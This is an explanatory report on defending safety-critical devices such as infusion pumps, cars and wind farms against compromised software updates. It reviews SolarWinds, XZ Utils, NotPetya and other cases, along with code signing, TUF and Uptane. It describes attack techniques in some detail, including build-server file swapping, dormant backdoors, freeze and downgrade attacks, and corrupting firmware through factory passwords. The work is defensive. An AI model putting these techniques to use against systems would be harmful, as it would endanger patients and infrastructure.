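# Defences against compromised software updates in safety-critical systems

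## What is a software update, and at which points can it go wrong?

A software update replaces part or all of the program, settings or data that a machine uses. Makers issue updates to correct errors, close security holes and add functions, and they often send them over a network to every copy of a product. A bad update sent this way reaches every machine that accepts files from that sender. A compromised update contains harmful code, whether an attacker added it or a programmer introduced it by mistake.

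Compromised updates are most dangerous in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and power plants all contain such systems. Engineers have various defences against compromised updates, though much of the evidence about them comes from ordinary software. Each defence protects part of the route from the developer who writes a change to the machine that runs it, and relies on the rest being secure. The example of a single change to a hospital device shows the whole route.

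### A new dose limit

An infusion pump delivers fluid, often a drug, into a patient's body at a controlled rate. A "smart" pump alerts the operator to any setting outside preconfigured limits, according to the *Infusion Pump* glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A 2014 article by the ECRI Institute, a patient-safety organisation, describes two kinds of limit in an excerpt published by TechNation. The pump prompts the nurse to confirm a dose outside a soft limit and will not deliver one outside a hard limit.

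Most such limits sit in the drug library, a file that a hospital's own clinical staff compile and load onto each pump. The rest of the pump's behaviour comes from its firmware, a program stored in the pump and run by its controller, the small built-in computer that drives the motor. *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a pump server on the hospital network can distribute both the library and the firmware.

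A new dose limit can therefore reach a pump by a short route or a long one. In the short route, a hospital pharmacist edits the library, which takes no programming because the library is data. The long route starts at the manufacturer. Suppose a pump maker decides that no pump should deliver a certain painkiller above a fixed rate, whatever the hospital's library permits, and writes that hard limit into the firmware.

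### From the author to a signed file

A programmer first writes the limit in source code, the human-readable text of a program. The change may be three lines that compare the requested rate with the maximum and, if it is higher, refuse the request and sound the alarm. The programmer can easily make a mistake here, such as typing milligrams for micrograms, which sets the limit a thousand times too high, or covering continuous infusion but forgetting the bolus, a single quick dose. An attacker who has stolen the programmer's password can make the same edit on purpose.

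A colleague then reviews the change, but an attacker can get around the review. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework for protecting software between its source and its users, and its *Threats & mitigations* catalogues many such attacks. For example, an attacker can submit a harmless change, get it approved, and alter it before it enters the official source. Software that cancels an approval after any edit prevents this. However, requiring two people to sign off on a change doesn't ensure that either understands the code. SLSA has no remedy for a reviewer who approves without reading, a change crafted to look innocent, or two insiders who collude.

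The three new lines are a tiny part of what the pump will run. The firmware also includes dependencies, which are components written by other people, such as an operating system or a module for the wireless network. These have their own dependencies and tools, so a weakness can come from a supplier several steps removed from the pump maker. A contributor to the network module might introduce a security hole by mistake, which the maker would then include in its next release. An attacker could also take over the contributor's account and publish a malicious version of the module. Some packages run code when they are installed, before the build begins, and SLSA warns that this code can steal passwords and signing keys from the machine it runs on.

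The next step is the build, which turns source code and its components into the program a machine runs. Its central tool is the compiler, which translates source code into instructions that the controller can execute. An engineer may by mistake build with the test settings, which switch the dose limit off so that testers can run the pump at full speed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) also counts faulty development tools among the sources of error in finished systems. An attacker can interfere with the build deliberately. In an example from SLSA, someone compiles one file with an option that replaces an access check with the constant answer "true", then leaves the result in a store of compiled files, where the next legitimate build picks it up. The same attack on the pump would make every dose pass the limit check, and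 reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source code because it would still be correct.

The maker now signs the result. A computer calculates a hash of the file, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one byte. The maker uses this hash and a key it keeps secret to make a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check who approved the file and that it is unaltered. Every pump leaves the factory with this public key.

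The draft *Technical Advisory on Secure Update Mechanisms* from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), describes the signing procedure for a thermostat, and a pump could use the same scheme. The maker writes and signs a manifest, a short file that lists the firmware's hash, the device model, the version and an expiry date. In ENISA's design, a second "root" key stays offline and is used only to authorise the everyday signing key, so that the maker can replace the everyday key if it is stolen. At this stage the maker might sign the wrong file by mistake, such as a test build, which would then carry a valid signature. An attacker would try to steal the secret key or gain access to the machine that uses it.

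### From the signed file to the running pump

Distribution takes the file from the maker to the hospital's pump server and then to the pumps. Engineers call this over-the-air delivery if the last step is wireless. An administrator can assign the update to one ward and overlook another. An attacker who controls the server cannot forge the signature but can keep offering last year's genuine manifest, so the pumps get no notice of the fix. ENISA calls this a freeze attack, and the manifest has an expiry date to prevent it.

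At installation the pump checks the signature, the hash, the model and the version. In ENISA's design it then writes the new firmware into the idle one of two memory slots and leaves the running copy unchanged. A pump with a single slot has no spare copy, so if a nurse unplugs it halfway through the installation when the battery is weak, it may be left with an incomplete program. An attacker can also attempt a downgrade attack, which makes a device install an old, genuinely signed version that has a known weakness. A signature check alone will accept that version. ENISA's design guards against this with a counter in protected memory that rules out older versions and rises only after the new firmware has started and passed its health checks.

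Activation happens when the pump restarts from the new slot and the new limit takes effect. The new firmware may then misread the hospital's existing drug library and halt. Malicious firmware may start normally, pass every health check, and cause harm a month later.

Activation can also be delayed for a long time. A wireless pump typically downloads a drug library first, and then someone has to restart the pump and confirm by hand. *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays* (2018) found delays in 11 of 12 health systems, with medians between 22 and 192 days and a maximum of 661. Staff may not notice these delays. In *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates*, a survey of five health systems in Indianapolis, only 18% of respondents knew that a pump in operation might hold an outdated library.

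A well-run programme does much better. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* reports that Parkview Health tries each library in a training system first, then typically reaches 75% of its pumps within 72 hours. The pumps that take longer tend to be in storage rooms or ambulances. All these figures are for libraries. Firmware also needs a restart, so hospitals probably meet the same obstacles with it, but none of the three sources measured this.

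### Faulty and malicious updates

Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious faults, which someone introduces to cause harm, from nonmalicious ones, which come from mistakes and bad decisions. They call a fault active while it is producing an error and dormant otherwise. Together, these distinctions explain why a test that is good at finding mistakes can be useless against an attacker.

FDA's *Infusion Pumps* page places software defects among the most frequent types of reported pump problem. An ordinary defect appears whenever its conditions arise, whoever is using the pump. MedTech Dive reports a recall of Ivenix pumps whose screens could freeze when a user entered a rate with two leading zeroes. An inspector who typed those keys on the same software would risk the same freeze as a nurse. More testing therefore raises the chance of finding such a defect. If a defect appears on average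 once in 1,000 pump-days, a trial of 3,000 pump-days has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of exposing it, provided that the trial resembles real use.

An attacker chooses the conditions under which malicious code runs. Avižienis and colleagues list logic bombs and timing bombs among malicious faults. These are pieces of code that lie dormant until some condition holds or some date arrives. The code could run only on pumps with one hospital's serial numbers, or only when no test equipment is present. If the date falls after the trial, watching the pumps during the trial cannot expose the code, however many pumps take part.

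This also makes it harder to rank dangers by probability and consequence, as safety engineering does. Bishop (2015), in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, accepts that the consequences of random and deliberate events can be modelled in the same way. But while the likelihood of random events stays fairly constant, the likelihood of deliberate ones varies and is hard to quantify, and the list of possible attacks keeps growing.

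In practice, innocent errors and deliberate attacks overlap. An innocent error often creates the vulnerability that an attacker later exploits. If an attacker writes milligrams instead of micrograms, the code is identical to what an honest mistake would produce, so it may be impossible to tell from the code alone whether the error was deliberate.

### Why a pump is not an office computer

If an update breaks an office computer, people lose work, but if it breaks an infusion pump, a patient may get too much of a drug or none. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares office computers with those that control physical processes, most of them industrial. For the latter, it puts human safety first and rules out any security measure that impairs safety.

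NIST estimates that office equipment lasts three to five years and control equipment 10 to 15 or more. Control equipment often remains in use after the supplier of its operating system has stopped issuing fixes. Restarting a machine is the usual remedy in an office, but it may be unacceptable in a plant that runs continuously, and operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. An infusion pump is easier to schedule because staff can update it between patients, though not during an infusion.

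Regulation also constrains updates. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a pump's manufacturer has validated it in one defined configuration under FDA rules, so a hospital should change settings only on the manufacturer's guidance. A changed program may need new validation, which takes time and money even when the change fixes a security flaw. Many pumps also lack the capacity to run added security software.

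Leaving such machines without updates is also dangerous. NIST counts unpatched software among the greatest vulnerabilities a system can have. O'Brien and colleagues report that the industry applies patches monthly, mostly to pump servers, and updates yearly. At that pace, a known vulnerability in a pump could remain unfixed for many months. Every defence that delays bad updates also delays good ones, and in a safety-critical system a delayed fix can lead to injury.

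### Which defence protects which step

Two defences at the same step add the most protection when they depend on different people, keys or machines. For example, a signed build record is only as trustworthy as the build platform that issues it. If an attacker controls that platform, independent parties can detect it by repeating the build on their own machines.

| Defence | Step it protects | What must still be honest or sound |
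|---|---|---|
| Two-person review | Source code, review | At least one of the two people, who must also understand the change; the system that enforces the rule |
| Cooldown: refusing dependencies younger than a set age | Dependencies | The recorded release date; outsiders who find and report a bad release before the wait ends |
| Formal verification: a computer-checked proof that a program meets a stated specification | Source code; also the build, if the proof covers the compiled program | The specification; the proof checker; the compiler, if the proof covers only the source |
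| Signed build record (an attestation of provenance: which source, builder and settings produced the program) | Build | The build platform and its signing key; the source code that the record names |
| Reproducible build: the same source gives the same file, bit for bit, and rebuilders confirm it | Build | The source code; at least one rebuilder; any compiler or tool that all rebuilders share |
| Digital signature | Distribution, installation | The holder of the secret key; every step before signing; the public key and checking code in the device |
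| Version counter against downgrade attacks | Installation | The protected memory that stores the counter; the start-up code that reads it |
| Activation delay: a set wait before the update takes effect | Activation | Someone who examines the update during the wait; a working way to cancel it |
| Staged rollout: a small group first, then more | Activation | The first group's reports; the assumption that harm appears there and appears early |
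| Rollback: return to an earlier version that worked | After activation | The earlier version; recovery code that the bad update cannot alter |
| Containment: limits on what the updated program can do | After activation | The barrier or separate safety device, which must lie beyond the update's reach |

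## How have attackers got malicious code into trusted updates?

An attacker can get in at almost any step of the route that the pump's dose limit followed. In the best-documented cases, attackers got in through the build system, a person allowed to publish releases, the server that hands out updates, or the device itself. If the malicious code is already in the program when the maker signs it, it gets a genuine signature. An attacker who gets in after signing has to steal the signing key or find a device that does not check signatures. Most of the cases involve office and server software, and only the last, an attack on Polish wind and solar farms, reached equipment that controls a physical process.

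### The build system: SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for monitoring and managing computer networks. Intruders broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The intruders first rehearsed by putting test code into an update, which SolarWinds unknowingly shipped in October 2019, as Krebs on Security (2021) reports.

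The real attack began in February 2020, when the intruders installed a program called Sunspot on a build server. CrowdStrike, a security company, describes how the program worked in *SUNSPOT*. Once a second, Sunspot checked whether Microsoft's build tool was running and, if so, whether it was building Orion. It then checked one source file against a stored hash to make sure that it was the expected version, saved a copy, and replaced the file with an altered one before the compiler read it. When the build ended, Sunspot restored the original. The altered file added a backdoor (a hidden way for an attacker to control the machine) that investigators named Sunburst. The intruders also switched off compiler warnings around their own lines so that those lines would not produce warnings in the build log.

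In the SolarWinds attack, the altered file existed only while a build was running. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* confirms that the attackers never modified the company's source code repository. SolarWinds signed the compromised build as it signed every release. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public analysis of the attack, reports that one malicious component carried a SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020.

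The backdoor stayed dormant on a customer's server for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days. It then searched for antivirus and analysis tools, and stopped if it found certain ones. It contacted the attackers for instructions only after these checks. A customer who tried the update on a test machine for ten days would have seen Orion working normally.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The attackers could not use the backdoor on servers without internet access because it could not receive instructions there. Isolation would have protected a medical device from this backdoor in the same way, but not from a timing bomb,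 which needs no instructions.

FireEye, a security company, found the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own network. It notified SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. That was almost nine months after the March signature and 14 months after the rehearsal. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that nobody, including the US government, had detected the attack before FireEye, according to The Washington Times (2021). But SC Media reports that two customers had earlier sent SolarWinds support inquiries that, in hindsight, seem to have been about the attack.

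SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. An attacker would now have to tamper with all three in the same way.

### A maintainer, or a maintainer's account

Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who had to hide from the company's developers, the XZ Utils attacker became one of the project's developers. XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan, whose real identity is still unknown, sent a first small improvement in October 2021 and then contributed useful work. In 2022 several accounts with little other history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. By early 2023 Jia Tan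 could change the source code directly, and soon afterwards began to publish releases.

Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, more than two years after that first contribution. The harmful machine code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed sample files for testing, and did nothing by itself. The script that extracted it and built it into the program was only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributors download and build from. Release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script there did not look suspicious. A distributor who checked the archive's signature would have found it valid, because Jia Tan had signed the archive. The backdoor also used a feature that OSS-Fuzz, a public automated testing service, had turned off in its test builds in 2023 at Jia Tan's request.

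On some Linux systems, the remote-login program, SSH, loads the XZ library, and on those systems the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring database speed on a test version of Debian, a widely used edition of Linux, when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time. Login attempts took about 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. Freund traced the delay to the XZ library and published the finding on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release.

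By then several test editions of Linux included the backdoor, though the main stable ones did not, and there are no known victims. The discovery depended heavily on luck, because Freund would have had no reason to look if the backdoor had run half a second faster. Freund could also read the source code and take the system apart, which a nurse with a slow infusion pump cannot do.

Attackers can steal a maintainer's account far more quickly than they can earn one by gaining a project's trust. OVHcloud, a French web-hosting company, publishes a command-line tool on GitHub, a site that hosts source code and finished releases. On 19 October 2026 an attacker used a developer's account to replace the finished files of five existing versions with ones that stole passwords and keys, according to Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026). The attacker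 left the source code alone, so users who built the tool themselves were safe. OVHcloud's automatic tests and vulnerability scans missed the malware because they run during the build, and the attacker swapped the files afterwards. OVHcloud had not switched on a GitHub setting that prevents changes to published releases.

The account had been under someone else's control for about seven months, but a customer reported the problem and OVHcloud blocked the files 94 minutes after they appeared. *Batten Down Your Packages*, a review by Google's threat analysts (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), reports that such quick discoveries are common with open-source packages. The malicious versions of axios, a popular web component, lasted less than three hours in March 2026.

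### The update server

An attacker who controls the update server can reach every customer without touching the source code or the build. The most destructive example began with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. The security company ESET found a backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates from April, May and June 2017, with clean updates in between. The backdoor collected each company's tax registration number, which let the attackers identify whose computer they had reached. It sent the data to M.E.Doc's own server, so the traffic looked like a routine check for updates.

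On 27 June 2017 the attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, used this access to release NotPetya. Nobody had noticed the backdoor in the 74 days since the first malicious update. NotPetya encrypted disks and demanded a ransom, but paying could not bring the data back. It also spread between computers by itself, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, so it reached many organisations that had never installed M.E.Doc. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. Heritage Valley Health System, which runs hospitals in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

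It is hard to tell at what stage of the update process the attackers added the M.E.Doc backdoor. They delivered it through the maker's update server, but it was inside one of the program's own components, and ESET thought it very unlikely that the attackers could have written it without access to the source code. If they could also alter the program before release, the maker itself might have signed the backdoor.

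The attack on the backup program AOMEI Backupper shows more clearly what attackers can do when they control a server. Between April and July 2026, attackers altered files on the company's servers for five to ten minutes at a time, then restored the originals, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026). One of these files specified which package the program should download and the checksum to expect. A checksum is a hash without a signature, so the attackers could calculate one for their own package, and the program accepted it.

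The short windows made the attack hard to confirm. Security software from ManageEngine recorded a suspicious installation on two customers' machines on 28 May but was set only to log such events. A customer raised the alarm on 7 June. ManageEngine's researchers then downloaded files from the same addresses but got only clean ones. They monitored the servers continuously and caught a malicious version on 16 July. Even then, AOMEI said its initial review had found no evidence of a breach. The number of victims is unknown. In a similar case, according to Vanderlee and Carrera, attackers controlled the hosting for updates to the text editor Notepad++ from June to December 2025.

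cPGuard is a security program for web servers. An attacker with a stolen key to its update storage uploaded false versions within five minutes on 2 November 2026, as Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* reports. Over the next 70 minutes or so, about 2,950 servers installed one and ran it as root, the account with complete control of a Linux machine. It collected passwords and access keys and left behind a hidden way back in. OPSShield, which makes cPGuard, put the time from the attacker's first probe to the false update at about ten hours and said that AI tools are making such attacks faster. It's unclear who noticed the attack or whether the servers checked a signature at all. The stolen key only gave access to the storage, so a check against a separate signing key would probably have stopped the update.

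### Was the eScan malware validly signed?

There is a dispute over how attackers got malicious code into updates for eScan, an antivirus program from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. On 20 January 2026 they placed a malicious file on one of eScan's regional update servers. The company told SecurityWeek (*eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*) that the file was available for about two hours and reached a small subset of customers, but gave no number. The security company Kaspersky saw attempted infections on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia.

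Infosecurity Magazine reported that Morphisec, another security company, said the attackers had signed the file with a compromised eScan certificate, which let it pass as legitimate. A certificate is a document that ties a public key to a named owner. Morphisec advised users to stop trusting this one. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) instead calls the signature "fake, invalid". *When Security Software Becomes the Threat*, from a third company, Dream, links the malicious update to an eScan certificate that proved invalid in certain verification scenarios. An attacker can copy a genuine certificate from one file to another. The second file then appears to come from the maker, but fails a complete check because its contents do not match the signature. This would fit all three descriptions, though none of the companies has confirmed it.

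The disagreement affects which defence to choose. A working signature check would have stopped the attack if Kaspersky is right that the signature was invalid and customers' machines ran the file anyway. It would have accepted the file if Morphisec is right, because the attackers could sign as eScan. Kaspersky's account is easier to test because the company examined the file in detail and published the certificate's serial number.

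Morphisec and MicroWorld also disagree about who discovered the attack, although discovery took less than two days either way. Morphisec said it detected the attack within hours on its customers' machines. MicroWorld says its monitoring caught the problem before anyone outside told the company.

Repair took longer because the malware had cut eScan off from its update servers. MicroWorld could not send an automatic fix, so customers had to ask its support staff for a repair tool. Kaspersky found that the malware also changed the displayed date of the last update to the current date, so users would think their protection was up to date. A device maker that relies on a second update to undo a bad one could also find that its devices can no longer receive updates.

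### Device firmware: the attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged some of the equipment by loading corrupted firmware onto it. They came in through remote access to each site, and no supplier sent the firmware, so this was not a supply-chain attack. The attack still shows that a device's own update function can accept corrupted firmware from an intruder.

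Each farm connects to the grid at a substation, which is usually unstaffed. A controller there reports to the grid company and carries out its commands. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team, every affected site had a remote-access gateway that faced the internet and accepted a password without a second proof of identity. The attackers could reach the controllers through the gateway.

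Most of the farms used Hitachi RTU560 controllers, which still had their factory passwords. The attackers logged in with an account named "Default", which had permission to change the firmware. They uploaded a firmware file after overwriting 240 bytes at the program's starting point with meaningless data. The processor repeatedly reached an invalid instruction, crashed and restarted. The file was labelled version 13.5.3.0, which none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained it elsewhere and prepared it in advance.

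Hitachi had added a function in version 13.2.1 that checks the signature on new firmware, but operators had to switch it on. The affected controllers ran four versions, only one of which was recent enough to have the function, and no operator had enabled it. Even if one had, attackers might have bypassed the check through a known flaw that Hitachi fixed only in version 13.7.7.

A signature check would not have protected the other equipment either, because the attackers had enough control to break it without a false update. They used factory passwords to log in to controllers from the Polish maker Mikronika and deleted all the files. They reset other devices and gave them unreachable network addresses, which slowed the repairs.

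The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms went on generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time. The damage was visible at once, though the attackers had been preparing for weeks and had changed settings on one operator's computer as early as 8 December.

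On the same morning, the attackers also stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their path from a wind farm's wireless router, through a private mobile network managed by the grid company, to a controller at the plant that still had its factory password. They switched the plant's controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password, without changing any firmware. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, so customers kept their heat and power. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

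### Comparing the cases

| Case | Way in | Known reach | From first malicious release to discovery | Who noticed | Would a strict signature check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build server | Up to 18,000 downloads; fewer than 100 customers hacked | Almost nine months | FireEye, an outside company | No; the maker signed it |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Trusted maintainer | Test editions of Linux; no known victims | Five weeks | An engineer working on other software | No; the maintainer signed it |
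| OVHcloud, 2026 | Stolen developer account | Not known | 94 minutes | A customer | Yes, if the account gave no access to the signing key |
| M.E.Doc (NotPetya), 2017 | Update server, perhaps also source code | More than 12,500 machines in Ukraine; 64 other countries | 74 days | The victims, when their disks failed | Uncertain; the attackers may have altered the program before release |
| AOMEI, 2026 | Update server | Not known | Ten days from the first confirmed case; the attack began in April | A ManageEngine customer | Yes, if the signing key was not on the server |
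| eScan, 2026 | Regional update server | Hundreds of machines seen by Kaspersky | Less than two days | Disputed: Morphisec or the maker | Disputed; only if the attackers lacked the signing key |
| cPGuard, 2026 | Stolen key to update storage | About 2,950 servers | Not known; servers installed it for just over 70 minutes | Not known | Probably, with a separate signing key |
| Polish farms, 2025 | Remote access, factory passwords | At least 30 farms | Same day | Operators, when contact failed | Only the Hitachi firmware, and only with the check enabled and its flaw fixed |

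A strict signature check works best against attackers who can access the server or the published files but not the signing key. It would not have stopped the attacks on SolarWinds and XZ Utils, which took the most patience to prepare. To stop those, someone would have had to compare SolarWinds' finished program with its official source code, and the XZ Utils release archive with its public source code.

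Discovery times range from 94 minutes to almost nine months. How the malicious code behaved seems to explain this range better than how the attackers got in. The OVHcloud attacker offered the same crude password-stealing program to everyone, while the SolarWinds attackers waited and then chose a few targets among thousands. These figures leave out attacks that nobody has found yet, so the true average is probably longer.

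In at least five of the seven attacks on software makers, people outside the company noticed first. ManageEngine and Morphisec could detect the attacks because their monitoring software was running on customers' computers. A malicious update could stay hidden longer on the many pumps that cannot run such software than on an office computer.

Only the Polish attack hit industrial controllers directly, and there the farms kept running. Public cases of attackers reprogramming safety equipment are even rarer. The best known is Triton, a 2017 attack on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Vanderlee and Carrera judge that attacks on makers' own code and update channels are also rare in ordinary software. But operators of physical equipment may not recognise an attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the Polish heating plant when its turbine stopped, and the operator assumed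 that they had made a mistake. The operator reported the stoppage for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it already knew of the other attacks that day.

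## How does a device check that an update comes from its maker?

In the simplest check, the infusion pump with the new dose limit refuses any file that was not signed with the maker's one secret key. Programmers call this code signing. The maker must protect the secret key at the company, as well as the public key and checking code inside each device, for as long as any device is in use.

### Secure boot and the single key

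Secure boot checks a device's software every time the device starts. When a pump powers up, its processor first runs a short program in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after the pump leaves the factory. This program uses a public key, also fixed in the chip, to check the signature on the boot loader, the program that starts everything else. The boot loader then checks the main firmware in the same way, and the pump will not run anything that fails. Engineers call the unchangeable program and key the root of trust. Secure boot also catches firmware that someone wrote into the memory by another route, which a single check when the update file arrives would miss.

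A valid signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file is still safe to run. Until July 2026, PCs with Secure Boot accepted 11 old "shims", small signed boot loaders with known flaws, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026). The problem went back to 2013. *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an attacker could use an old shim instead of finding a new flaw. The signatures had no useful end date, so PCs accepted the shims until someone noticed and revoked them.

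If an attacker steals the maker's only signing key, every device will accept whatever the attacker signs. The maker can't easily recover, because it has to send every device a new public key, and the devices will accept that update only if it is signed with the stolen key. The attacker can sign a rival update with the same key.

### Four roles instead of one key

The Update Framework (TUF) is a free design for update systems that limits the damage from a stolen key or a hacked server. Updates are held in a repository, which is one or more servers. *Uptane*, a 2016 conference paper by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, lists 17 organisations and projects whose software repositories attackers had broken into at least once, including Microsoft, Debian and GitHub.

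TUF divides the maker's authority among four roles. Each role has its own key or keys and signs its own small file of metadata, which is information about the updates.

| Role | What it signs | Where the maker usually keeps the keys | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid public keys for all four roles | Offline, with several people | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved firmware file | Offline | Files that the maker never approved |
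| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Often on the server | Mix-and-match and downgrade attacks |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest, with a short expiry date | On the server | Freeze attacks |

A pump that checks for an update starts from the root file it received at the factory. It looks for a newer root file, and accepts one only if enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones have signed it. Next it downloads the timestamp file, checks its signature and expiry date, and reads which snapshot is current. The snapshot gives the version of the current targets file, which gives the hash and size of the firmware. The pump installs the firmware only if everything matches.

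The pump blocks downgrade attacks (called rollback attacks in TUF) by remembering the version numbers in the last timestamp and snapshot files and rejecting anything lower. In a freeze attack, an attacker hides a fix from the pump by resending old files. The timestamp file blocks this because it expires, perhaps after a day, and an attacker without the timestamp key cannot make a new one.

A mix-and-match attack combines files that the maker never released together. Suppose a new version of the pump's dose program needs a new version of its motor program. An attacker could offer the new dose program with the old motor program, and both signatures would be valid. The snapshot lists the versions that belong together, so the pump would reject the pair.

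The recorded file sizes stop an attacker from filling a device's memory with an endless download. The holder of the targets key can also delegate signing, for example by letting the supplier of the pump's wireless module sign files for that module only. A thief who took the supplier's key could then sign malicious files for the wireless module but not for the dose program.

Signatures cannot get an update through a blocked network. The Update Framework's *Security* accepts this and asks only that the device recognise that it may be missing something. When metadata expires, a safety-critical device should refuse new installations and raise a warning, but it should keep working, because a pump that shuts down over an expired file could hurt the patient it is treating.

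### Stealing the keys one at a time

Suppose the pump maker gives one root key to each of five employees, who keep the keys offline in different offices. A new root file needs signatures from any three of the five employees (a 3-of-5 threshold). The maker signs the targets file with a single offline key. The snapshot and timestamp keys are on the update server, which issues a new timestamp every day.

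An attacker who controls the hospital's connection but has only the timestamp key cannot install malicious firmware on a pump. The attacker can, however, sign a fresh timestamp each day that points to the old snapshot. This keeps the pump on its current version until the snapshot expires, perhaps after a week. The attacker could also give the timestamp an enormous version number, so that the pump later rejects the maker's genuine, lower-numbered files. TUF's developers call this a fast-forward attack. The maker can undo it by issuing a root file with a new timestamp key, which makes the pump discard the stored version number.

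If the attacker also has the targets key, they can sign a list that approves malicious firmware. Only the snapshot can then block the attack. If it records the hash of the genuine targets file, the pump will reject the forged list. But TUF also lets the maker record only a version number, in which case the attacker can put the expected number on the forged list, and any pump that has not yet fetched the genuine list will accept it. The attacker may not need to do this, because the snapshot key is on the same server as the timestamp key. Someone with all three keys can install any program on every pump that checks for updates through the hacked server.

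The root key-holders can still take back control if three of them sign a new root file that replaces the stolen keys. Each pump that receives this file will then reject the attacker's files. However, an attacker who still controls the server can withhold the new root file until the old one expires, which may take months. Pumps that already run the malicious firmware may need repair by hand, since that firmware can switch off the checks.

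An attacker has to steal three of the five keys to take over the root role. If each key independently had a 5% chance of being stolen over some period, the chance of at least three being stolen would be about 0.12% (10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵), compared with 5% for a single root key. The maker can also still use the root role after losing two keys to a fire or a forgotten password. These benefits mostly disappear if all five keys are in one safe, or if all five employees use the same faulty key-storage device.

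Requiring more signing keys does not help when the maker unknowingly signs a compromised update. SolarWinds' staff believed the backdoored version of Orion was their own product, so they would have approved it with five keys as readily as with one. Kuppusamy and colleagues explicitly exclude a hacked build system from the attacks they try to prevent.

### Two repositories for a car

A car is harder to protect than a pump because it contains many computers from many suppliers. These computers, called electronic control units, run everything from the engine to the seat belts, and the carmaker may not have their source code. An attacker can make a car fail without stealing any key by sending different units genuine software versions that are incompatible with each other.

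Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles and splits the maker's side into two repositories. The Image repository holds every approved program and provides the same metadata to every car. People manage it with offline keys and update it perhaps every two weeks or monthly. The Director repository selects what each car should install. It has to respond to each car immediately, so it is automated and its keys are online.

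An update begins when the car's main unit, the Primary, sends the Director a signed list of the software every unit is running. The Director checks the list, works out which new versions are compatible, and signs instructions for that one car. The Primary then downloads the programs, along with metadata from the Director and the Image repository. A unit that performs full verification installs a program only if the Director has selected it and the Image repository's key-holders have approved it.

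Many units have slow processors or little memory, so Uptane lets them use partial verification, in which they check only the Director's signature on the targets file. According to Uptane's deployment guide, an attacker who has the Director's targets key and can send messages on the car's internal network can install malicious software on such a unit. The unit also has no truly secure way to cancel a stolen key, because it does not process root files. A carmaker that wants full verification for the brakes therefore has to pay for a chip that can handle it.

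| What the attacker controls | Units with full verification | Units with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Director and its online keys | Can withhold updates or choose harmful combinations of genuine programs | Can install malicious software, given access to the car's internal network |
| Image repository's server, without the offline keys | Cannot approve a new program | Cannot approve a new program |
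| Image repository's offline keys, without the Director | Can approve a malicious program but cannot tell a car to install it | The same |
| Both repositories and their keys | Can install malicious software | Can install malicious software |

Someone with the Image repository's keys could still get a malicious program installed if the carmaker unknowingly scheduled it through the Director. A hacked supplier could have the same effect by submitting a malicious program for signing in the normal way.

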